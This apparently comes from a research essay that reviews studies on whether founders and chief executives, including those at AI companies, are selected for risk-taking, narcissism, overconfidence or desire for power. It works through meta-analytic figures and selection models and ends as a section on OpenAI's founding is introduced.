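*Risk Taking Propensity of Entrepreneurs* (Brockhaus, 1980) compared 31 business owners in St. Louis County, Missouri, with 31 managers who had just changed employers and 31 who had just been promoted. The owners ran their businesses themselves and had left their previous jobs within the last three months. Everyone read 12 dilemmas, such as whether an engineer with a safe job should join a risky new company, and gave the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risky option.

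Scores could range from 12 to 120, with higher scores meaning more caution. The founders averaged 71, the managers who had changed employers 72.5 and the promoted managers 67. Differences of this size could easily be chance. If anything, the promoted managers were the boldest. Given how widely the scores varied, a randomly chosen promoted manager had about a 60% chance of being bolder than a randomly chosen founder.

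The study was small, and Brockhaus estimated it had a 73% chance of detecting the sort of difference he was looking for. Its advantage over most later work was that the businesses were too new to have failed, so the sample still included the founders whose businesses soon would.

Stewart and Roth (2001) pooled earlier studies in *Risk propensity differences between entrepreneurs and managers* and reached the opposite conclusion. Founders were more inclined to take risks than managers, and the differences were larger between founders who mainly wanted their company to grow and those who mainly wanted a family income. AI founders belong in the growth-focused group. Averages for all founders, many of whom run a shop or a trade, may therefore understate how willing AI founders are to take risks.

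Miner and Raju challenged this in 2004 with 14 other studies, in which founders looked more cautious than managers. *Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs* (Kerr, Kerr and Xu, 2017), a review of research since 2000, reports that the 14 studies used projective tests, in which a researcher interprets people's responses to something vague, such as an inkblot. Stewart and Roth replied in *Data quality affects meta-analytic conclusions* (2004) that adding those studies raised methodological problems. The choice of test seems to matter a great deal, since Rauch and Frese note in *Let's Put the Person Back into Entrepreneurship Research* (2007) that it fully explained why results varied among the studies in the 2001 analysis.

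In *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019) tested whether founders really take risks or merely think of themselves as risk-takers, by observing people's choices as well as asking them. They analysed 999 survey replies from tenants of a group of shared office buildings in Boston, Cambridge and St. Louis, where start-ups work alongside outposts of large companies. As a reward, respondents could take a $5 gift card or enter a draw for a $2,000 one. A ticket was worth only $2 on average, so anyone who entered gave up $3 in expected value for a small chance at the larger prize.

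Across two self-ratings and the draw, founders scored 22–41% higher on risk tolerance than employees who had never filed for a patent. Chief executives and other leaders who hadn't founded their company scored 13–24% higher than those employees. The gap between founders and hired leaders was smallest for the draw, which suggests founders exaggerate a little when they describe themselves. Kerr and colleagues warn that running a start-up may have made the founders more risk-tolerant, in which case the difference isn't a selection effect.

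The best evidence that selection plays some part comes from studies that measured people before they started companies. The review by Kerr and colleagues describes one by Hvide and Panos (2014), which used investment records for 400,000 Norwegian men in full-time jobs. About 6,300 of them later founded companies, and men who owned shares were about 50% more likely to do so. If a fifth of all the men had owned shares, about 27% of the founders would have, so most founders would still have been men who owned none.

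Wealth can also lead people to found companies even if they have no strong taste for risk. Hall and Woodward (2010) calculated from the payoffs of venture-backed start-ups that a person with fairly ordinary caution and $188,949 in assets would be indifferent between founding one and drawing a salary, while someone richer would prefer to found one. Several AI founders were already wealthy, so their starting another company is weaker evidence of an appetite for risk than it would be for someone who mortgaged a house to do it.

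All of this concerns risks to founders' own money and careers. An AI company that cuts corners on safety puts other people at risk, and being willing to gamble with your own money doesn't mean you are indifferent to other people's safety. *Missing the boat*, a study of highly successful entrepreneurs, found that their choices between imaginary ventures depended partly on whether the money was their own or investors', and that 83% chose one of the two ventures with the lowest chance of a loss. By contrast, *Risk Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (2015), which compared entrepreneurs with managers and others in experiments, concluded that a willingness to risk losses is what sets entrepreneurs apart. These findings could both be right, because entrepreneurs can be more willing than managers to accept a loss and still prefer the venture least likely to cause one.

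### How far founders and other people overlap

The overlap between two groups' bell curves is a more useful figure than the difference between their averages, which can sound larger than it is. An overlap of 100% means that founders and everyone else are indistinguishable.

Rauch and Frese combined 116 samples covering 26,700 people and asked ten experts to rate how much 52 traits matter for running a business. The experts agreed that 11 were important, including self-efficacy (a general belief in one's ability to cope). Together, these traits correlated with being a founder at *r* = 0.247, after a correction for the unreliability of personality tests. The correlation for traits the experts considered unimportant was 0.124.

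If founders and non-founders are equally numerous, founders' average exceeds other people's by

*d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

standard deviations. An *r* of 0.247 gives a *d* of 0.51, which leaves 80% of the two curves overlapping.

| Trait | *r* with being a founder | Overlap | Chance that a random founder outscores a random non-founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | 0.378 | 68% | 72% |
| Need for autonomy | 0.312 | 74% | 68% |
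| All traits matched to the work | 0.247 | 80% | 64% |
| Need for achievement | 0.219 | 82% | 62% |
| Risk-taking | 0.102 | 92% | 56% |

Founders differ least from non-founders in risk-taking, the trait people most readily associate with them. Rauch and Frese's estimate of the difference is about the same size as Stewart and Roth's, so the 92% overlap between the two groups is a fair summary of both estimates. The experts disagreed about whether risk-taking matters for a founder's job.

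The shared-office survey may imply a larger gap. For instance, suppose employees average 2.7 on a five-point scale of risk tolerance and founders average 30% more, or about 3.5. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the two groups' scores overlap by 69%. Founders who rent desks next to MIT are probably more like AI founders than the average business owner is, so their results may be the better guide.

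The table has no row for desire for power. The closest of the 52 traits was need for dominance, but Rauch and Frese give no separate result for it. The omission seems typical of the field. *Psychometric refinement and validation of the Entrepreneurial Personality Inventory*, published in August 2026, cites a meta-analysis of the seven traits most consistently linked to entrepreneurship. Those traits include risk-taking, self-efficacy and a wish for autonomy, but none of the seven is about controlling others.

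Need for autonomy is a wish to escape other people's power, so it shouldn't be used as a substitute for measuring the desire to hold power. People who score high on it dislike supervisors and rules and want to set their own goals. Someone who founds an AI company because they can't bear to work under the head of their last one might score very high and have no interest in governing anybody. Both wishes can still lead someone to run a company, since that is the surest way to avoid having a boss.

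None of these figures is very secure. Krieweth, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Studies in Entrepreneurship*, searched for every published attempt to repeat an earlier entrepreneurship study and found 58 over 30 years. Only eight repeated the original method on new people from the same population, and only two original studies had been repeated twice.

### Confidence and crowded markets

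Founders differ most from other people in self-efficacy, but a questionnaire can't show whether a confident person is overconfident or simply good. Camerer and Lovallo (1999) separated the two in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, using an experiment in which people played for money.

In each round, players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. Players who stayed out neither won nor lost money. With a capacity of four, for example, the entrants would make a combined $50 if four people entered, $10 if eight did, and $0 if nine did.

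Players were ranked by chance in some rounds and by their scores on a test of skill or knowledge in others. More people entered when skill counted, and they made less money. Since the same people faced the same prizes and losses in both versions, a taste for risk can't explain the difference. They must have thought they were better than the other entrants, which couldn't have been true of all of them.

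The effect was strongest in groups whose members had volunteered after hearing that knowledge would help them win. They forecast plenty of competitors, but seem to have overlooked that the others had volunteered for the same reason and were also good. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake reference group neglect.

AI company founders are in a similar position. A researcher may be right to think that they are more able or more careful than 99% of their profession, but forget that their competitors come from the same small group. The defensive founders in the earlier example made this mistake when they assumed that every existing company was careless. But losing in the experiment cost $10 a round, and people may think harder before they commit ten years of their lives to a company.

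Outside the laboratory, founders' results are poor enough to suggest that many were too hopeful. In their review, Kerr and colleagues cite figures showing that more than half of start-ups close within six years and that three quarters of founders leave with no equity. This doesn't prove overconfidence, because a person who knew the odds might still have wanted the small chance of a fortune. Kerr and colleagues doubt that existing tests of risk tolerance can distinguish it from optimism.

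### Narcissism

Research on narcissism among founders is recent and limited. *Narcissism and Entrepreneurship* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) found just 33 publications on the subject, 23 of which reported data. Overall, people who score high on narcissism are more willing to take risks and more likely to say they intend to start a company.

Narcissists also seem to be worse at several things a founder needs to do. Liu and colleagues conclude that narcissism makes it harder to find opportunities, acquire resources and learn from failure, partly because narcissists make poor use of other people's advice and tend to favour projects that will win admiration over those most likely to succeed. An attempt to build AGI offers an unusual amount of admiration, which might draw narcissists even if their narcissism later holds them back.

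A newer study from the Complutense University of Madrid looked at 591 working-age adults in Spain. People who scored higher for narcissism and psychopathy (impulsiveness, arrogance and low empathy) also had stronger entrepreneurial tendencies, and the link was stronger for narcissism (Petrova, 2026, *Narcissism and psychopathy linked to entrepreneurial mindsets*).

"Entrepreneurial tendency" here means agreeing with statements about how often one spots business opportunities or comes up with new ideas. Many participants were employees, and the study did not count companies they had built. Narcissists are likely to overrate their own ability to spot opportunities, so the correlation might come entirely from boasting. The study gives very little reason to think that narcissists are more likely to found a company, let alone one that trains frontier models.

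### Which founders last

A trait that leads people to start companies may not help them stay in business. The Norwegian shareholders were more likely to start companies, but their companies had about 25% lower sales and a 15% lower return on assets than those of other founders. Hvide and Panos had predicted this, reasoning that a cautious person starts a company only with a very good idea, while someone who doesn't mind risk will settle for a mediocre one. The unilateralist's curse is a similar problem, in which people with a lower bar for acting go ahead with worse projects.

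Across the studies that Rauch and Frese pooled, the traits matched to the work had a correlation of 0.250 with success. At that correlation, a founder who is above average on such a trait would have about a 58% chance of doing better than the median founder. For risk-taking, the correlation was 0.103 and the chance would be about 53%. The risk-taking correlation is close to the weaker of the two used earlier to illustrate the selection formula.

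Confidence helps only up to a point. According to the review by Kerr and colleagues, Hmieleski and Baron (2008) found that in fast-changing industries, companies whose founders had high self-efficacy (belief in their own ability to succeed) did better if those founders were moderately optimistic and worse if they were very optimistic. If the result applies to AI, which is changing fast, the most optimistic founders should drop out, which would leave the race to people who understand the danger better than the optimism account supposes.

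The most detailed evidence on founders' risk tolerance and business survival comes from Germany. In *Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs and the Size of Their Firms*, Kardaslar, Kritikos and Menkhoff (2026) studied 2,815 people who own and run businesses there. More than half came from a special sample of Germany's largest shareholders, because ordinary surveys reach few people with big companies. Earlier research had found that founders with a high or very low tolerance for risk were more likely to leave business. Kardaslar and colleagues followed founders over time and found the same pattern, with survival most likely at a risk tolerance of 7 or 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

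Among people still in business, though, those with more tolerance for risk ran larger companies. Kardaslar and colleagues suggest that risk-tolerant founders choose projects that either fail or grow very big, so they are overrepresented among both the failures and the largest companies.

Looking only at survivors can create this pattern even if boldness never helps anyone to build a large company. In an invented example, 1,000 cautious and 1,000 bold founders start out together:

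| | Closed | Small company | Large company | Large companies as a share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cautious founders | 400 | 590 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 bold founders | 800 | 190 | 10 | 5% |

Each group produces ten large companies, so boldness doesn't change a founder's chance of building one. But a researcher who surveyed only the survivors would find that bold founders were three times as likely to run a large company, and might advise founders to be bolder. The only effect of boldness is to destroy 400 small companies, which makes large ones a bigger share of the bold group's survivors.

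If the bold founders had instead built 30 large companies, they would run three quarters of all the large ones, even though most bold founders had failed. In the first case, half the heads of large companies are bold, as were half the founders, so survival has not selected for boldness. The selection argument depends on something like the second case, because it is about who ends up running large companies, not whether taking risks is wise.

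The German results don't settle which case is closer to the truth. When Kardaslar and colleagues added people who later left business, the link between risk tolerance and company size weakened but remained, which is some evidence that survivorship doesn't explain all of it. But they found no clear link among companies less than five years old, as would be expected if the link appeared only as small, risky companies closed. This could also mean that taking risks needs years to make a company larger. Their data mostly record each company's size at one moment, so they couldn't track companies' growth.

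Even the larger German companies were far smaller than OpenAI. In the sample chosen to include big shareholders, only a tenth of the companies had more than 100 employees. An owner who is slightly bolder than competitors may run a factory with 200 workers instead of 50, but that doesn't show that boldness has the same effect at a company that spends billions on computing.

The same study found that agreeable founders, who tend to cooperate and give way, were more likely to leave business than disagreeable ones. Founders who insist on getting what they want may therefore be more likely to stay in business. But agreeableness had no connection with company size, and standing one's ground in a negotiation is a much milder trait than wanting power over others.

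### What founders give up to keep control

The strongest evidence against the idea that companies reward a desire for control comes from Noam Wasserman's *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), which reported on 212 American start-ups. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years, and fewer than a quarter led their company to a stock market listing.

Wasserman then compared the value of 6,130 American start-ups in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017). A founder remaining chief executive was associated with a valuation 17–22% lower, and so was a founder controlling the board. If the two reductions compound, a company whose founder keeps both forms of control is worth 31–39% less than one whose founder has given up both.

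His explanation is that a growing company needs money and skills that its founder doesn't have, and the people who supply them want a say in return. A founder who refuses to share control has to do without some of that money and skill. Founders who care less about control would then tend to run, or at least own part of, bigger companies than founders who care most about it. If the same were true of AI, the race would work against people who want control, because a company that turns down money falls behind.

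Causation may also run the other way. Founders of mediocre companies may keep control because no investor wants it, while a very promising company attracts investors who insist on an experienced manager. Investors also set these valuations and may pay less for shares that come without influence.

Even if Wasserman is right about start-ups in general, AI companies may be an exception. They need far more capital than most start-ups do, which should give investors more leverage. But there are few people who can lead the training of a frontier model, and investors with billions to spend can't get into the race without them. When several investors compete for the same team, its founders can demand both money and votes. Musk, for example, has raised enormous sums without giving up his majority of the votes at SpaceX. (A later section looks at the terms other founders obtained.)

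Founders also still run four of the five companies in the first section's table. If each company had a one in four chance of keeping a founder in charge, as in Wasserman's sample, the chance of at least four doing so would be less than 2%. This comparison is crude, since the five companies aren't independent, Safe Superintelligence is only two years old, and Sutskever wasn't its first chief executive. Still, it fits the idea that AI founders have unusual bargaining power.

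This bargaining power depends on researchers being able to leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. A founder who wants voting power as well as money must therefore be someone talented people will follow, and a reputation for grabbing power could drive those people away.

If scarce talent lets AI founders grow their companies without giving up control, founders who want control lose the disadvantage they have in other industries. But they gain no advantage over a founder who is willing to share control and can raise just as much money. Competition would favour them only if keeping control helped a company win, for example by letting its head make large bets without waiting for a board. Wasserman's valuations suggest that investors generally expect founder control to make a company less successful.

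### Data that would settle the question

The review by Kerr and colleagues describes a study the field lacks, which would follow a large, representative group of people for years and measure their traits before any of them decided to start a company. Kardaslar and colleagues say that for owners of larger companies such data "do not yet exist".

For AI, researchers would first have to recruit people with the skill and contacts to start a frontier company, most of whom never will. They would need to measure desire for power separately from need for autonomy. They could measure overconfidence by comparing people's forecasts with the results, and colleagues' opinions would help correct for overly favorable self-descriptions. Over the next ten years or so, they would record who started a company, who came to run it, how much voting power they kept and whose company was ahead. They would also have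 to keep following those who failed or lost their jobs.

Researchers would also need a comparison group of equally able founders in a field such as drug development, where coming second is less disastrous. The race would be a likely cause only if AI founders already wanted power more than drug founders did before either group started their companies.

The main obstacle is the small number of founders to study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one Rauch and Frese found for risk-taking, a study would need about 375 founders and as many non-founders. It would need about 60 of each to detect a gap the size of their average for traits matched to the work. Fewer than 60 people in the world may have founded a frontier AI company, so the study would have to include founders of smaller AI companies, who are competing for much less than control of AGI.

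## Do chief executives' posts go to the narcissistic and the overconfident?

Founders become chief executives by starting a company, while most others, including Kavukcuoglu at Google DeepMind, are appointed by a board, an owner or a boss. But founders need other people's approval too, because investors choose whom to fund and researchers choose whom to work for. Research on who gets promoted is therefore some guide to the control stage, even at companies that their founders still run.

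Psychologists distinguish leader emergence (being seen or chosen as a leader) from leader effectiveness (leading well once chosen). If a trait helps people emerge but doesn't make them effective, organisations may keep promoting people who have it without benefiting from the trait.

### Narcissists make good first impressions

Narcissism seems to be such a trait. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled 18 samples on leadership emergence, covering 3,131 people, and 32 on leadership effectiveness, covering 5,593. In the most widely used narcissism questionnaire, people choose between statements such as "I like to be the center of attention" and "I prefer to blend in with the crowd". In a typical study of emergence, students discussed a problem in a group without an appointed leader, and then they or observers judged who had led.

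Narcissism had a correlation of 0.12 with emerging as a leader, or 0.16 after a correction for unreliable measurement. Its correlation with leaders' effectiveness was only 0.03 after the same correction, too small to distinguish from zero. More narcissistic leaders tended to rate themselves as more effective, with a correlation of 0.29, but the correlation was only 0.04 when their supervisors rated them.

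The good impression may not last. The correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. Grijalva and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which discussion groups met over several weeks. Members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but as hostile, arrogant and cold by the end.

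Narcissists tend to be extraverted, and Grijalva and colleagues found that this fully explains why they are more likely to emerge as leaders. Among equally extraverted people, narcissists had no advantage. This suggests that people don't look for narcissism in a leader, but they can still end up with narcissistic leaders by choosing extraverts. Extraversion has a correlation of 0.33 with leader emergence and 0.55 with narcissism. If groups chose leaders only for extraversion, the expected correlation between narcissism and emergence would be the product of the two, 0.18, which is about what the studies found.

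The power dimension of narcissism may matter in its own right. In the three studies in *Leader emergence*, people held discussions in groups of four without an appointed leader. In two of the studies, this dimension predicted who emerged as leader even after the analysis controlled for extraversion and the other main personality traits. These studies come closer to testing desire for power than most research on executives does. But narcissism questionnaires also include statements such as "I have a natural talent for influencing people", which expresses a belief about one's own skill that could be true.

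*Leader emergence and affective empathy* reports a correlation of 0.25 between leader emergence and "personalized power", a term psychologists generally use for wanting power for one's own ends. The study had only 96 participants, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.43.

### Psychopathic traits help less

The popular idea that psychopaths run companies has much weaker support. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, pooled 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders but tended to be slightly less effective in the role. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

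The averages combine different results for men and women. According to a summary by Landay and Harms, men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with such tendencies were less likely to be rated effective. They conclude that organisations are failing to screen out dangerous men.

The result also depends on what counts as leadership emergence. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* notes that the 2019 analysis linked psychopathy to the number of leadership positions people had held, but not to their peers' ratings of them as informal leaders. Perhaps people high in psychopathy impress their superiors more than their colleagues. In the study of 96 people, those who emerged as leaders scored lower on psychopathy.

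A newer meta-analysis, described in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026), points the same way as the finding on effectiveness. Among workers in general, those with stronger psychopathic traits did their own tasks worse, helped less and did more to harm their workplace. An employer who promoted people for good work would therefore tend to pass them over.

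### From a discussion group to the top job

The selection formula gives a rough idea of what these correlations would mean for chief executives. Guenzel and Malmendier (2020), in *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, calculate that 0.002% of the US workforce, or one person in 50,000, heads a company listed on the stock market. For so small a fraction, the successful people's average success score, *i*(*p*), is about 4.34. Multiplying this by the correlation between narcissism and emergence gives the average chief executive's narcissism, in standard deviations above the average worker's:

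| Correlation taken from | *r* | Average chief executive | Share more than 2 standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who had known the person under a week | 0.18 | 0.78 | 11% |
| All samples | 0.16 | 0.69 | 9% |
| Samples of working adults | 0.12 | 0.52 | 7% |
| Raters who had known the person for longer | 0.09 | 0.39 | 5% |

About 2.3% of all workers score as very narcissistic, and such people would be two to five times as common among chief executives. Even at a correlation of 0.16, though, about a quarter of chief executives would be less narcissistic than the average worker.

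The effect would be even smaller for psychopathic traits. If "weak" meant a correlation of 0.05, the average chief executive would score about 0.22 standard deviations above other workers, and 3.7% of chief executives would score more than two standard deviations above the average.

These calculations extrapolate a long way from the evidence. Twelve of the 18 samples were undergraduates, and looking like a leader to fellow students for an hour is very different from being chosen to run a large company. Guenzel and Malmendier cite a study of more than 5,000 American chief executives who had worked for an average of 21 years before getting the job. That gives colleagues plenty of time to see past a good first impression, so the bottom row of the table may be the best guide. But those executives had worked at an average of four companies, and each move gave them a chance to make a new first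 impression.

The formula also assumes that more narcissism always helps. Grijalva and colleagues tested whether this is true of effectiveness at work, using supervisors' ratings of 1,713 working adults in six organisations. Moderately narcissistic people got better ratings than those at either extreme. The pattern was clear in only two of the six samples and explained less than half a percent of the differences in ratings. If boards notice such a weak pattern, they might reject the most narcissistic candidates, and the figures in the last column of the table would then be too high.

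None of this involves AI or a race, so critics of the race also need evidence that racing makes the correlation larger.

### Promoting whoever gets the best result

Overconfident people can reach the top without charming anybody. Guenzel and Malmendier describe a model published by Goel and Thakor in 2008, in which managers compete to become chief executive:

1. Each manager runs a project. All of them dislike risk, but some underestimate how risky their projects are.
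2. These overconfident managers choose riskier projects than they would if they judged the odds correctly.
3. Riskier projects produce more extreme results, both good and bad.
4. The board sees the results but can't see anyone's ability, confidence or risk.
5. Because able managers get better results on average, the board's best policy is to promote whoever has the best result.
6. That person is overconfident more often than the share of overconfident managers would suggest.

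The board does nothing wrong here. Given what it can see, any other rule would get it a less able chief executive on average.

A made-up example that ignores differences in ability shows how this can build up over a career. Suppose a cautious manager's project always earns $10 million, while an overconfident manager's earns $30 million a fifth of the time and $5 million otherwise, which also averages $10 million. At first, one manager in ten is overconfident. At each level of the company, managers compete in groups, and the one with the best result in each group is promoted to compete against other winners.

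| Candidates for each post | Overconfident at the start | After one promotion | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% |

When ten candidates compete for each post, nearly half of those who reach the top are overconfident. When only two compete, almost none are, because the gamble usually loses to a safe result, as it does in Dekel and Scotchmer's small contests.

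The exact numbers depend on the kind of gamble. *Exploration and exploitation* (March, 1991) includes a model in which each competitor's result follows a bell curve. In that model, more variable results neither help nor hurt a competitor against a single rival of equal average ability. They help when there are more rivals, and as the number of rivals approaches infinity, the competitor's average stops mattering.

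If these models are a fair guide, the effect may be stronger when investors choose which AI founders to back than when their companies compete, because there are many would-be founders but only a handful of companies near the front of the race.

Guenzel and Malmendier point out that anything that leads a manager to take more risk has the same effect as overconfidence in such a contest, so someone who knew the odds and enjoyed gambling would do just as well. The model doesn't directly include desire for power, but that desire could matter if people who badly wanted the post took more risks to get it.

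March also expected competitors to choose their risks deliberately. Weaker competitors gamble because they can't finish first otherwise, and this forces more talented ones to gamble too. If they all gamble, the contest no longer favours people with a particular character but makes everyone reckless, as in the competition explanation.

### When the best record belongs to the luckiest

A board may also overrate success that comes from luck. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an early study by March of school superintendents in Wisconsin, whose careers looked close to random. The explanation was that repeated selection removes the least able people and leaves candidates who are all good and hard to tell apart. Small differences in luck, or in how candidates come across, can then decide who gets the job.

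Liu and Tsay also describe a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which early luck makes later success more likely. A product that happens to sell well at first gets attention, which increases its sales. Under these conditions, the most successful people can be less able, on average, than those just behind them.

For example, suppose 900 skilled managers each have a 70% chance of success every year. Another 100 are less skilled, with a 50% chance in their first year, but they work in a business where success breeds success. After a good first year their chance rises to 90% in each later year, and after a bad one it falls to 10%. After five years:

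- About 151 skilled managers and 33 less skilled ones have a perfect record, so 18% of the perfect records belong to less skilled managers.
- About 324 skilled managers and 15 less skilled ones have failed exactly once, so less skilled managers make up only 4% of this group.

A board that insisted on a perfect record would be four times as likely to hire a less skilled manager as a board that chose someone with a single failure.

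Pop music provides some evidence. Liu and Tsay report, from data on 8,297 acts in the US charts between 1980 and 2008, that musicians who reached the top 20 typically peaked between 40 and 45 with their next single. Those who had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects.

AI companies may be in a similar position, because an early lead attracts the money, researchers and computers needed to extend it. Investors who see a company ahead can't easily tell whether its chief executive is more skilled than the others or merely had a good start. Mistaking a good start for skill could put the wrong person in charge even if none of the candidates is reckless. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens showed in *When More Selection is Worse* that the average skill of survivors can first rise and then fall as selection continues, even when skilled people take no more or less risk than anyone else.

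### Do boards really choose overconfident people?

There is some evidence that they do. Companies that hire from within tend to pick the more confident candidate, according to *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020). Overconfident executives were especially likely to get the job where directors were entrenched or busy with other commitments. The paper suggests that such boards may confuse luck with skill after a confident executive's gamble pays off, much as in Goel and Thakor's model.

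Promotion at lower levels also seems to depend heavily on results. In data from 214 companies with sales staff, Benson and colleagues found that employers chose managers largely for their current sales rather than for traits that predict good management. Guenzel and Malmendier, who describe the study, note that this could be a sensible way to keep salespeople working hard, but it would still help overconfident people rise.

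Overconfident chief executives may then pick people like themselves. Guenzel and Malmendier report one estimate that overconfident chief executives are seven times as likely as others to appoint an overconfident finance chief.

Boards sometimes have good reason to want an overconfident chief executive. Most managers are more cautious with a company's money than shareholders would like, because a failed project could end their careers. Gervais and colleagues showed in a 2011 model that a moderately overconfident manager, who underestimates the danger, may invest closer to the amount that is best for shareholders, so a board might knowingly choose one. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* found a disproportionate number of overconfident chief executives in innovative industries, where boards would have the most reason to want them.

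Self-selection could produce the same pattern. Fast-growing companies can offer pay that rises steeply if the company does well, which appeals most to people who expect to do well. An AI company that pays largely in shares might therefore attract optimists even if its board doesn't consider candidates' personalities.

It is harder to show that chief executives were overconfident before they got the job. In personality tests that Graham and colleagues published in 2013, chief executives were much more optimistic than the public and than finance chiefs. But people become more overconfident when they feel in control and committed to a result, and a chief executive usually feels both, so the job itself may cause overconfidence. Experience may not correct it, because chief executives make few very large decisions, such as takeovers, and can easily take credit for those that go well and blame events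 for the rest.

### What such chief executives achieve

In a 2007 study of the computer industry, Chatterjee and Hambrick found that companies with more narcissistic chief executives had more extreme results, but not better ones on average. Chief executives seldom fill in personality questionnaires, so the study used indirect signs of narcissism, such as the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report and how far their pay exceeded that of the second-best-paid executive.

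A large photograph could be the publicity department's idea, and a large pay gap may only mean that the board thinks the chief executive is worth the money. Grijalva and colleagues also suspected that researchers who devise their own measures might unintentionally favour the results they expect. But they found no clear difference in the link between narcissism and effectiveness when they compared six samples that used such measures with those that used questionnaires.

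In March's model, a competitor with many rivals is more likely to finish first if its results are extreme, even if their average is ordinary. A narcissist who runs one of twenty competing companies would be more likely than the others to finish first, and also more likely to finish last.

Overconfidence has clearer benefits, at least for innovation. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh found in 2012 that companies with overconfident chief executives spent 27% more on research relative to their assets. They also obtained 9–28% more patents, and other inventors cited each patent 11–40% more often. The gains were concentrated in innovative industries. Researchers often classify executives as overconfident if they keep stock options that a cautious person would have cashed in, but keeping them could also be a sign of risk tolerance.

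These results give the selection argument some support at the survival stage, since an AI company that innovates faster is more likely to stay ahead. But patent counts don't measure harm to outsiders.

Such errors can be large even without a race for AGI. Giat and colleagues fitted a model to 118 pharmaceutical research projects and estimated that the managers in charge expected the projects to produce an average of $77.5 million a year. The true average was $24.4 million. Investors expected too little, $12.5 million.

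A new chief executive's personal history can also affect how much risk a company takes. Dittmar and Duchin found, as did Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, that company policies on average changed no more than usual after a chief executive left because of death, illness or planned retirement. But when the successor had lived through a company's financial distress earlier in their career, capital spending fell by 0.4–0.5 percentage points compared with companies whose new heads had not. Individual leaders can therefore matter even when the average shows no unusual change, because the effects of cautious and bold successors can cancel out.

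### Evidence that aggression doesn't pay

The best evidence against the idea that unpleasant people win power is a 2020 study by Anderson and colleagues. They measured students' personalities before the students started their careers, then measured how much power each had at work about 14 years later. Disagreeable people, meaning those who were selfish, combative and manipulative, had gained no more power than anyone else. Their aggressive behaviour helped them, but being less generous and cooperative hurt them about as much. Extraverts did gain more power.

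Anderson and colleagues measured personality first, so having power can't explain their result. The study is weaker evidence about AI companies, since few of the participants can have come close to the top of a large company. Disagreeableness also differs from desire for power. A friendly, cooperative person may want power very much and be better at getting it than a bully.

Kaplan and Sorensen studied people closer to the top, using a consulting firm's assessments of more than 2,600 candidates for senior executive posts, each scored on 30 characteristics such as "Aggressive" and "Holds People Accountable". Four factors accounted for most of the differences between candidates: general talent, whether they were stronger at getting things done or at dealing with people, whether they were more charismatic or more analytical, and whether they favoured strategy or detail.

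Candidates for chief executive were more talented, charismatic and strategic than candidates for other senior posts, and better at getting things done. People who are good at getting things done, in this sense, also tended to score high on aggressiveness and low on respect and teamwork. But the candidates hired as chief executives tended to be talented and good with people. Among those hired, the ones who succeeded tended to be good at getting things done.

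Tougher people therefore seem to have been more likely to become candidates, but boards seem to have favoured the gentler candidates among them. This is evidence that boards resist aggression, though doing so may hurt the company. But narcissists are charming on short acquaintance, so some of what boards take for interpersonal skill may be charm that wears off. The assessments did not score narcissism or desire for power separately, so they can't show which interpretation is right.

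### Does fiercer competition change who gets the job?

If a race favours narcissistic or overconfident people, their advantage should grow as competition intensifies. March varied the number of rivals, but only in a mathematical model. Grijalva and colleagues compared students with working adults and strangers with acquaintances, but did not compare posts by how many people wanted them. Anderson and colleagues came closer to testing this. They found that disagreeable people had no advantage even in organisations with a cutthroat culture, which counts somewhat against the claim about racing.

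The high number of overconfident chief executives in innovative industries is some evidence that races put such people in charge, since these industries often reward whoever is first. But innovative industries also have younger companies, pay more in shares and attract people who like new ideas, and any of these differences could explain the pattern.

A laboratory experiment could be fairly cheap. Researchers would measure participants' narcissism, overconfidence, risk tolerance and desire for power, then have them compete to lead a group. Some would face one rival and others nine. In some contests the winner would take the whole prize, while in others the runner-up would earn nearly as much. Researchers would vary the number of rivals and the division of the prize separately to distinguish their effects, because the race to build AGI involves both rivals and a prize for coming first. However,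 students playing for a few dollars would be a poor substitute for executives.

A study of real appointments would need records of both the winning and losing candidates, with their traits measured before anyone got the job. It would also need competition to change for reasons unrelated to the candidates, such as a patent expiring or a foreign rival entering the market. Otherwise, an ambitious chief executive might have caused the fierce competition being studied.

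Such a study would have to be large. If desire for power had a correlation of 0.1 with getting the job under weak competition and 0.2 under strong competition, researchers would need roughly 1,500 candidates in each group, or 3,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kaplan and Sorensen had nearly that many, so a few recruitment firms with similar files could probably supply enough candidates if they began testing them for desire for power.

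## What the fight over OpenAI shows, 2015 to 2026

Few studies of founders and executives measure how much people want power, so we can't tell from them whether the race for AGI rewards those who want control. OpenAI's early records are a different kind of evidence, because they show four founders (Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) bargaining in private over who would control AGI if they built it. OpenAI had about 55 employees at the time.

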